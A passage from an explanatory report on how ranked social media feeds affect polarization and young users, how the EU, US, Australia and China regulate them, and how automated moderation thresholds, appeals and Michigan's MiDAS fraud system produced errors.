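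In short surveys within the feed, participants also reported more anger and sadness when they saw more hostile posts, and less when they saw fewer. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so a platform that relied on user complaints to find harmful changes to its ranking would probably miss a change like this.

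Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on affective polarization and Gauthier and colleagues found none, but the results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues directly changed how many partisan insults users saw. Gauthier and colleagues swapped one whole feed for another, and a chronological feed can also be full of partisan insults if the user follows people who write them.

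*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such effects hold for longer and on other platforms. It reports results for a much larger group of 9,386 adults who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each person either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives.

Two of the alternatives reordered posts and comments to favour qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as likely to interest both sides. A fifth added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets.

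Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this change came from participants feeling cooler towards their own party, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 2.1-degree increase in warmth in the earlier experiment.

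Of the five alternatives, only the one that also demoted insults and outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. The estimates for the other three were in the same direction. Stray and colleagues found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they had registered in advance, and some of these may be due to chance. The polarization result would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees in direction with the result Piccardi and colleagues had obtained by a different method.

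Both teams convert their effects into years of rising polarization in the United States. By that measure, 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years and 2.1 degrees about three. The conversion is correct but makes the effects sound larger than they are. Someone who had rated the other party at 30 degrees would now rate it at 32. Stray and colleagues also found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other side, which are closer to what people fear from polarization.

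### Engagement and what people want

Stray and colleagues expected people to spend less time with the five alternative feeds, which the platforms had not tuned to hold users' attention. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. Although these changes are trivial for any one user, the rise on X suggests that its ranking was not maximising time on the site, at least among desktop users. Companies therefore can't assume that every change in favour of calmer politics will lose them business.

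However, participants with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media than the control group. The drop was clearest among those who received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes, even though adding news was among the best treatments for reducing polarization. People may have missed the posts that the news displaced, or they may find news unpleasant.

Time on X went up while reported experience across the three platforms went down, which is a problem for anyone who treats engagement as a measure of what users want. Stray and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed political tweets the platform had recommended to them. This also points to a gap between engagement and what users want, because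 angry replies to those tweets still count as engagement. Stray and colleagues class this work as observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

A post's position in a feed partly determines whether people choose to read it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and asked them to pick one to three of the ten posts to read further. The researchers rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different places. Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the list reduced the odds that someone would choose it by about 40 per cent. For example, if 30 per cent of people would choose a post at the top, about 20 per cent would choose it in the lower half.

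Participants clicked more on the posts at the top, but they rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Position also made no detectable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested their points-based news list on human participants. As the simulations had predicted, people read more extreme and more divided news when the list was personalised and rewarded highlighting than when it had neither feature. The researchers changed both settings together, so the human experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

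### Evidence on children and teenagers

The experiments described here studied adults. Meta's 2020 studies, the two reranking experiments, and the Reddit simulation all required participants to be at least 18, and the average participant in Gauthier and colleagues' study was about fifty.

Some of the findings probably apply to teenagers too, since there is no obvious reason why they would be unaffected by which post is at the top or would not follow accounts that a ranked feed shows them. But the experiments don't show how large these effects are at fourteen. They also mostly measured outcomes such as feelings towards political parties, while parents worry more about sleep, body image, self-harm and compulsive use. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on life satisfaction and Stray and colleagues found none on well-being, but neither result is much reassurance about a child.

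Surveys that compare teenagers who use social media heavily with those who use it lightly can't show whether heavy use causes unhappiness, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more. Even if the heavy use came first, the surveys couldn't separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else about using the app, including messages from classmates and lost sleep.

An experiment in which teenagers gave up an app would show whether using it affects their mood and sleep, but not how much of any effect comes from the ranking. To isolate the ranking, researchers would have to randomly assign teenagers to ranked or chronological feeds, on their phones and with their parents' consent, and then follow their mood and sleep for months. Platforms are best placed to do this because they already run such tests on their users. Until such results are public, the lawsuits over harm to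 minors will have to rely on other evidence about how ranking affects minors.

### How far the results reach

The measured effects are small. Gauthier and colleagues found the shift only among people who had chosen the chronological feed and then switched to the ranked one, so it would be a mistake to multiply their result by X's whole American audience. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, puts that audience at around 54 million adults, based on a Pew Research Center survey. Most users were already on the ranked feed and may have shifted long before the study began, by an amount that nobody measured.

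The participants were also volunteers and not typical users. In the 2020 experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3 per cent of people who saw the invitation took part, and the participants with an unaltered feed used Facebook 73 per cent more than the average American user. Gauthier and colleagues included only people who used X at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects among occasional users. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained almost no politics.

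The browser extensions introduce an error in the opposite direction because they work only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. A participant in Stray and colleagues' experiment could see a calmer version of X on a computer and the ordinary version on a phone. Changing every feed a person sees could therefore have a larger effect than the one the researchers measured.

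The systems that researchers tested have also changed. X has replaced its prediction model and changed its weights since Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, so today's feed may not push opinion in the same direction or by the same amount. The finding that people keep following accounts a ranking introduces to them is more likely to hold, because it depends less on the particular weights.

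Every experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people while the rest of society kept its old ones, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. If a platform demoted insults for everyone, politicians and journalists who rely on it for attention would have a reason to write differently. The change would also reach people who never open the app but read about the posts in a newspaper. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to make a platform-wide change more powerful than their experiment suggests. That is plausible, but writers could also learn to produce whatever the new ranking promotes, including outrage phrased politely enough to pass as reasoning. A platform could learn more by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions and leaving it alone in others, which researchers with a browser extension can't do.

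## How ranked feeds are regulated

None of the main laws on ranked feeds requires a person to approve a ranking before a user sees it. There are far too many rankings for people to review, and the harms that regulators worry about rarely show up in a single ranking.

Regulators look at the system as a whole. In November 2025, the European Board for Digital Services, a body of EU regulators, published its first annual report on the risks of very large platforms. According to Pingen's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Board attributed these risks to a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects rather than to individual pieces of content.

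### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. The law firm Freshfields explains the DSA's rules on recommender systems in *DSA decoded # 10* (2026). Platforms must state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any settings that let users change them. They must also explain the parameters' relative importance, but need not list every parameter or reveal its weight.

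A platform could presumably comply by stating that predicted replies count for more than predicted likes. That statement would have been true of X both before and after it boosted replies to friends' posts in July 2026. Under the duty, users learn roughly what a feed rewards, but a company can change how it ranks posts without changing the disclosure.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users must also offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, which broadly means using personal data to infer things about users beyond what they have supplied. The alternative is often a chronological feed, according to *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Platforms can keep the profiled feed as the default. Switching away from it may not undo the ranking's influence, as the experiment on X suggests.

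The largest platforms must also assess how their algorithms contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, threats to fundamental rights or harm to minors, and take proportionate steps to reduce those risks. For example, if a video platform finds that teenagers who watch a few diet videos soon see little else, it might limit how many such videos the system shows in a row, test the change and record the result. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the platform has met its obligations, including whether its measures are adequate.

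Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender system works and how the company tested it. Vetted researchers can request data that is not public. Freshfields thinks this access could extend to the datasets that companies use to train and assess their systems, although it must be weighed against trade secrets, security and users' privacy. If researchers do get these datasets, they could begin to fill the gap in the evidence on teenagers.

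Each platform writes its own risk assessment, which is a weakness of the scheme. The eSafety Commissioner notes that platforms use different definitions and data collection methods, which has made the assessments and audits inconsistent. An auditor may be able to confirm that a company followed its own method but unable to tell whether its feed is safer than a competitor's.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok, X and Meta

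The European Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms, and its most advanced cases on feeds concern TikTok. The Commission opened an investigation in February 2024 and has issued two sets of preliminary findings on the app's design.

The first, on 6 February 2026, concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of compulsive use. TikTok itself chose what to measure in its assessment and, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană*, a Romanian news report, ignored indicators such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

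The Commission also judged the existing safeguards ineffective. TikTok automatically sets a one-hour daily limit for users aged 13 to 17, but they can easily dismiss the warning (Nairametrics, *EU rules TikTok's addictive design breaches law*, 2026). The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

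The second set of preliminary findings came on 6 November 2026 and dealt with the ranking more directly. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends. The European Commission calls this the "rabbit hole effect" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* and says it can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Pressing "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may not stop more of them from appearing, as Loupia (2026) explains in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. The findings echo two Amnesty International studies, which Dittmer (2026) describes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* Amnesty found that when children engage with videos about mental health, the feed can lead them towards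 depressive and suicidal content.

Both sets of findings are preliminary. Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) reports that after the February findings TikTok could inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission would consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

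In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for misleading blue checkmarks, a deficient advertising archive and poor access to data for researchers. The fine did not concern X's feed. The Commission had opened a case on X's recommender systems in December 2023. Pingen reports that it extended this case in January 2026, when it also began investigating X's use of the AI tool Grok.

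In May 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over concerns that the design of Facebook and Instagram might encourage addiction and rabbit holes among minors. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok made it difficult for researchers to obtain public data. This affects feeds indirectly, because outsiders need such data to check what a feed promotes.

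### Section 230 and the First Amendment

In the United States, much of the pressure on platforms over their feeds has come from lawsuits, and platforms have two main defences. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects them from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to control speech.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 also covers a platform's recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that it did, because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v.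 Google* (2023) without settling the question.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

Under these rulings, a company that calls its ranking its own speech strengthens its claim to First Amendment protection, but it also invites the argument that Section 230 no longer applies.

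### The trials over harm to young users

Lawyers for young users have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over the apps' design. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a Los Angeles judge ruled that Section 230 does not automatically bar claims about product design, according to Thubron's *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial*. The jurors therefore had to decide whether the apps' features had caused harm, apart from anything people posted.

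The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, had used YouTube and Instagram from a young age and blamed them for her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The defence pointed to family turmoil and other causes outside the apps. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube.

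New Mexico sued Meta under different laws. A jury found in March that the company had misled consumers about safety and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, a claim that states have used before against polluters and tobacco companies.

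The table gives the main outcomes, using figures from these reports and from The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026).

| Case | Main claims | Outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley's case, Los Angeles, March | Negligence and failure to warn | $6 million: $4.2 million from Meta, $1.8 million from Google, YouTube's owner | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico, jury, March | Misleading and unfair practices | $375 million | Meta says it will appeal |
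| New Mexico, judge, August | Public nuisance | $567 million and changes for minors | Meta says it will appeal |

In early June, the judge in Kaley's trial rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, and Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

The verdict for Kaley is evidence that a jury can blame an app's design for one person's injuries. It doesn't show how much ranking harms teenagers in general, or even how much of her own injury came from ranking, since her lawyers blamed infinite scroll and autoplay as well as the recommendations. More than 3,300 similar lawsuits have been filed in California's state courts. A second trial began in late October but ended within days without a verdict because the last remaining defendant settled, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during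 trial*.

Unlike the Los Angeles jury, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to change its apps. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the five-year decree includes monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications. But the judge refused to order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, and repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

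One court let a jury award damages partly over infinite scroll, while another declined to order Meta to remove it. The type of remedy may explain some of the difference. A company that pays damages can still decide what to change, whereas such an order would have put a judge in charge of how the feed works. The appeals may show whether that distinction holds.

### Meta's settlement and the state laws

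On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the cost at up to $17.1 billion, while Reuters put the cost of the settlements at up to $18 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. New Mexico and Florida did not join.

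NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the changes that Meta accepted for users under 18. The apps will limit use to two hours a day by default and block it from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Young users will be able to choose a feed that is not personalised. An independent auditor will have extensive access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general. The alternative feed and the auditor resemble two of the DSA's main duties, but here they come from a contract rather than a statute.

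Under the deal, if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, Meta pays more and the daily limit falls to one hour. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. This argument serves Meta's interests, but it is plausible and is a reason to prefer a rule that covers every platform.

In 2024, California and New York passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. In broad terms, both laws cover feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or their device. A feed of accounts the user has chosen to follow can still be lawful. The laws therefore regulate the data used for ranking, without requiring the platform to judge whether a post is good or bad for a child.

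NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court blocked a provision on displaying like counts but declined to block the law's restrictions on feeds, partly because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about each platform. New York's law was to take effect only after the state's attorney general issued detailed rules.

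### Australia and China

The Australian paper goes furthest toward human review. Its recommended measures include using human review as a "circuit breaker" for content at risk of being amplified. For example, the system might stop recommending a fast-spreading post until an employee had looked at it.

This would be feasible because the employee would review posts rather than rankings. Suppose, with invented figures, that users publish 300 million posts a day and one in 100,000 spreads fast enough to trigger a check. Reviewing those 3,000 posts at ten minutes each would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 full-time employees. Such a check might catch a dangerous hoax, but it would do little about rabbit holes, where each video may be harmless but seeing two hundred of them is a problem.

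The paper's recommendations are not binding. Under Australia's existing rules, platforms are expected to take reasonable steps to make their services safe, and the eSafety Commissioner can require them to report on those steps. The government has also committed to legislating a duty of care that would require platforms to prevent foreseeable harm. Some social media platforms must already take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. In March 2026, the government tied the definition of those platforms more closely to recommender features such as endless feeds. This gives companies a legal reason to consider feed design, though their obligation under the rule is to keep children off their platforms.

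China regulates recommendations more directly. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies must not use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and those with the power to influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Some of these rules resemble the DSA's, but the provisions also require platforms to promote information that fits "mainstream values". Platforms must also set up ways for people to intervene manually, particularly in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches, and this intervention can be used for censorship as well as safety.

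### The objection that ranking is speech

The main objection to regulating feeds is that a government that controls ranking also controls speech, and China's rules give this objection some force. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and in a free country no official may overrule her. If a regulator can make a platform demote hostile posts, a later regulator might use the same power to demote criticism of the government. The platform might also remove lawful posts in advance to avoid a fine, without users knowing.

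Supporters of regulation reply that the state can regulate design without regard to content. A block at midnight applies equally to videos about chess and videos about self-harm, and a ban on using a child's viewing history affects every post, regardless of its content. X's ranking formula only adds up predicted reactions, which is not much like editing, so that part of the system looks like the kind of feed the Supreme Court did not rule on in *Moody*. However, X's staff also write filters and demote certain posts by hand, which is much closer to editing, so courts may have to treat different parts of one feed differently.

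The case for content-neutral rules is convincing for limits on time, notifications and the use of personal data, but weaker for rabbit holes. A neutral rule could say that no topic may fill more than a fifth of a feed, but it would treat a teenager who loves football the same as one who keeps seeing videos about starvation. A rule aimed only at harmful topics would be more precise, but somebody would have to decide which topics are harmful. The Commission's second case against TikTok involves that kind of judgement because it singles out content about sadness, isolation and body image. The DSA tries to contain the danger of such judgements by requiring platforms to consider fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they reduce risks. How well that works depends on what the Commission accepts as a remedy.

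### Whether any feed has changed

There is little public evidence so far that these duties have changed what people see. The clearest case of a law altering a ranking is X's filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which is narrow and comes from outside the EU and the US. In December 2025, TikTok agreed to binding commitments under the DSA on its advertising archive, which shows that a case can change a company's practice without a fine. But the archive is for checking advertisements and does not affect the feed.

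Users can now choose an alternative feed because the DSA requires one. The eSafety Commissioner reports that platforms often do not disclose how many people do so, and that researchers generally believe these feeds are rarely used. People who try them often switch back. Content controls are also little used. In a survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, only 26 per cent of users said they had ever used them. Another Ofcom study found that young people became less likely to use the controls after reading how they restrict content, perhaps because they were curious about what they would miss.

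Defaults that a child can't switch off will probably have more effect than optional settings. Meta's two-hour limit is such a default, but it restricts how long teenagers can scroll and doesn't change the order of posts. The non-personalised feed would change the order, but it is optional. Meta's new auditor could at least find out how many teenagers choose it.

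## Automatic removals, suspensions and refusals

Some narrow systems take adverse actions against particular people, such as removals, suspensions, refusals or penalties. A ranked feed, by contrast, influences people without refusing them anything. Adverse actions are often clearly right or wrong, unlike the order of a feed, so their errors are easier to count if someone reviews the decisions afterwards.

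### From data to adverse action

These systems all take in data about a case, such as the words of a post, the phone used to log in or the wages an employer has reported. A rule or a learned model turns the data into a score, and if the score crosses a threshold, the system takes the adverse action.

The payment app that locked the woman's account at noon worked this way, and so does a filter that deletes spam. A ride-hailing company such as Uber can suspend a driver by the same steps. Rule-based software at a benefits agency also needs a cut-off, even if it produces nothing that looks like a score. The cut-off could be the smallest gap between declared and reported wages that triggers a demand for repayment.

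A score describes a group of similar cases. If a well-tested model gives a login a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent, about one in ten logins with that score belongs to an honest customer, and the score doesn't show which. The software locks every account above the threshold in the same way, whether its score barely crossed the threshold or was far above it.

### What moving the threshold does

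Suppose that users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 break the platform's rules. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the property a system is meant to detect, is 0.5 per cent. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) catches 90 per cent of the posts that break the rules and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 4,500 posts correctly and 9,950 wrongly, so only 31 per cent of its 14,450 flags are correct.

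Most of the posts flagged are innocent, because the 1 per cent error rate applies to 995,000 innocent posts and the 90 per cent detection rate applies to only 5,000 violating ones. The platform can change this proportion by moving the threshold. The middle row below shows the classifier just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same model.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts caught | Rule-breaking posts missed | Innocent posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
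|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,900 (98%) | 100 | 49,750 (5%) | 9% |
| Middle | 4,500 (90%) | 500 | 9,950 (1%) | 31% |
| High | 3,000 (60%) | 2,000 | 995 (0.1%) | 75% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high saves 8,955 posts that follow the rules from removal but lets through 1,500 more that break them, a ratio of about six to one. The better choice depends on the rule. Deleting six harmless jokes to stop one more advert for fake sunglasses is excessive, but most people would accept it to stop one more post showing child abuse. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the platform needs a better model, better data or human reviewers.

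The platform can involve people by using two thresholds. The software automatically removes posts that score above the high threshold and sends those between the middle and high thresholds to reviewers. In the example, the reviewers would receive 10,455 posts, which at 30 seconds each is about 87 hours of work. If they made no mistakes, the platform would catch the same 4,500 rule-breaking posts as before but wrongly remove 995 instead of 9,950. Prior review takes little time here because it covers only the doubtful cases, but it is tedious, since six out of every seven posts in the queue break no rules.

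The reliability of a flag also depends on which posts the classifier checks. Suppose the platform runs it at the middle setting only on 100,000 posts that users have reported, and a fifth of these break the rules. With the same error rates as before, the classifier now flags 18,000 posts correctly and 800 wrongly, so 96 per cent of its flags are right because the base rate is higher.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide to how often a classifier flags something wrongly or misses something it should flag. The classifier with the middle threshold is 99 per cent accurate, although more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.5 per cent accurate.

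The EU's DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures that the eight largest social media platforms reported for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. For users' content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 per cent and a recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches) of 0.15 per cent. Taken literally, these figures mean that its tools missed nearly all rule-breaking content despite being almost 99 per cent accurate. That is hard to believe, and YouTube may have calculated recall unusually, but it is a good reason to ignore an accuracy figure reported alone.

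Precision, the share of flags that are right, is the more useful figure for people whose posts disappear. The eight platforms reported values between 86 and nearly 100 per cent, far above the 31 per cent in the example. This may be because they set high thresholds or run their models mainly on suspicious material. They also assess their own precision. Even high precision leaves many errors at this scale. TikTok sent about 169 million statements of reasons (the notices a platform must give when it restricts content or an account) in those six months and marked 91 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. If its reported precision of 97.6 per cent applies to the automated decisions, about 3.7 million of them were wrong, or some 20,000 a day.

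### Nine million automated decisions a day

Platforms must send a copy of each statement of reasons to a public database, with personal data removed. At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43 per cent of them for fully automated decisions. In February, heise online's *50 million times right* had reported over 3.6 billion from 266 platforms, with about half of the decisions automated. The automated share may have fallen because a hundred more platforms had begun to report, rather than because people now make more of the decisions.

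Most of these decisions concern product listings rather than political speech or personal photos. Maynard, who describes the database on a personal website, finds that Google Shopping alone accounts for the large majority of statements, nearly all of them for listings. The eight social platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied submitted 630 million statements in half a year. The 43 per cent figure also relies on the platforms' own labels, and Facebook and Instagram label none of their decisions as fully automated.

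With those reservations, 43 per cent of 3.80 billion over 180 days comes to about 9 million automated decisions a day. Checking each for 30 seconds would take about 76,000 hours a day, or about 9,500 eight-hour shifts. Thirty seconds may be enough for a listing that is plainly for a banned product, but not for a sarcastic post in a dialect the reviewer half understands. At five minutes per decision, the total rises to about 95,000 shifts a day.

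### The duties to give reasons and hear complaints

The DSA lets the software act first but requires the platform to give the user an explanation and a way to object. Under the text of the law published by the Council of the EU, the platform must provide a statement of reasons that identifies the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or contract term the content allegedly broke. In the statement, the platform must also disclose whether it used automated means and explain how to challenge the decision. The user should have the statement by the time the restriction begins.

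The duty to notify users also applies when a platform demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. Users can't easily detect demotion themselves. Platforms don't have to notify users when a post only gets a low ranking score. They also don't have to send notices about deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, so spammers don't get an explanation of how the platform caught them.

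Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. It must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

Lawyers disagree about how much human work this requires. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that staff need only supervise the complaint system, not read every complaint. They point to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) that applies human review to "systems". They also think reading every complaint would be bad policy, because it would need an enormous workforce of badly paid, overworked moderators who would tend to approve whatever the software had decided. They would rather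 have fewer, better-trained experts examine representative samples of decisions and correct the faults they find in the system.

The recital supports their argument, but under the article itself, decisions on complaints must not rest solely on automated means. If software rejects a complaint that nobody reads, the platform does not seem to have complied.

Reviewing appeals would also take less work than Griffin and Stallman feared. Users appealed 165 million decisions in two years, or about 226,000 a day, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Giving each appeal five minutes would take around 2,350 eight-hour shifts a day across all platforms in the EU, while Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators worldwide when Griffin and Stallman wrote. People might appeal more often if they knew that somebody would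 read their appeals, but the task still looks feasible, unlike reviewing every decision.

Griffin and Stallman's case for sampling is stronger, because a sample can include people who never complain. But sampling doesn't help a user whose complaint falls outside the sample. They acknowledge this where the stakes are highest, and would generally let anyone who loses all access to a platform appeal to a human.

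A user who loses the internal complaint can go to a certified out-of-court body, at little or no cost. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

### What 50 million reversals mean

Users appealed 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. The European Commission presents this as a success for users' rights, and it was one for the people who got their posts and accounts back.

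The 30 per cent reversal rate covers only decisions that users appealed, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions. Users presumably appeal more often when they think they have a good case or a lot to lose. If platforms had made decisions throughout the two years at the rate the database showed in September 2026, the total would be about 15 billion. Users would then have appealed roughly 1 per cent of all decisions, and platforms would have reversed 0.3 per cent.

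The true error rate could be well above 0.3 per cent, because most people with a justified complaint may never have made it. Reversals are also an imperfect sign of error, since a platform may restore a harmless post out of leniency, or uphold a bad decision because the second look was as hasty as the first. The figures cover decisions by both people and software, so they don't show which makes more mistakes. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, so the company judging a complaint had usually written the rule as well.

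To estimate the error rate, an independent reviewer would have to draw a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody appealed, and check each against the original content. The public database alone isn't enough because it doesn't contain that content.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The US state of Michigan came closer than the platforms have to checking decisions that nobody had appealed. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether benefit recipients had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system could issue these findings without any staff involvement, and it also judged cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that innocent people had been fined tens of thousands of dollars.

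The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to the union newspaper Michigan Building Trades.

The full review came out in August 2017, in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

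| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85 per cent figure is better because it covers all the automatic findings that people hadn't appealed. However, the state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had often found a real overpayment and wrongly classified it as fraud. A wage record can show that two numbers differ, but not whether somebody lied or misread a form.

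Investigators seem to have helped, as the reversal rate was about half as high in the cases where one took part. But the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have received easier or harder ones. Even with an investigator involved, the reversal rate was 44 per cent, which is far too high for accusations of fraud.

The agency's method of calculating weekly wages helps to explain why the staff missed so much. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 per cent of them, according to an earlier announcement, the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

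A woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaged over thirteen weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked in every week for which she claimed. She has done nothing wrong, and a higher threshold wouldn't help her much, because the fault is in the average that the software compares with it. Human review can correct this kind of error only if the reviewer has information besides the average, such as a weekly payslip, or the authority to reject the method.

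### How the burden of proof made the errors last

Reuben Steiger argues in *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece about public benefits in The Contrarian, that automated fraud findings shift the burden of proof from the accuser to the accused. In Michigan, a finding stood unless the claimant challenged it, which was difficult for several reasons.

To contest a fraud accusation, people had to understand it and have evidence against it. In 2016 the state's auditor general found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, FOX 17 reported. A weekly breakdown of wages would have cleared many of the accused, but employers held that information, and the agency itself later had difficulty getting it from them. For the oldest cases, source documents were often no longer available even to the agency's own staff, according to a 2014 report quoted by Government Technology.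 A claimant accused over work in 2007 would have needed payslips that were six or seven years old.

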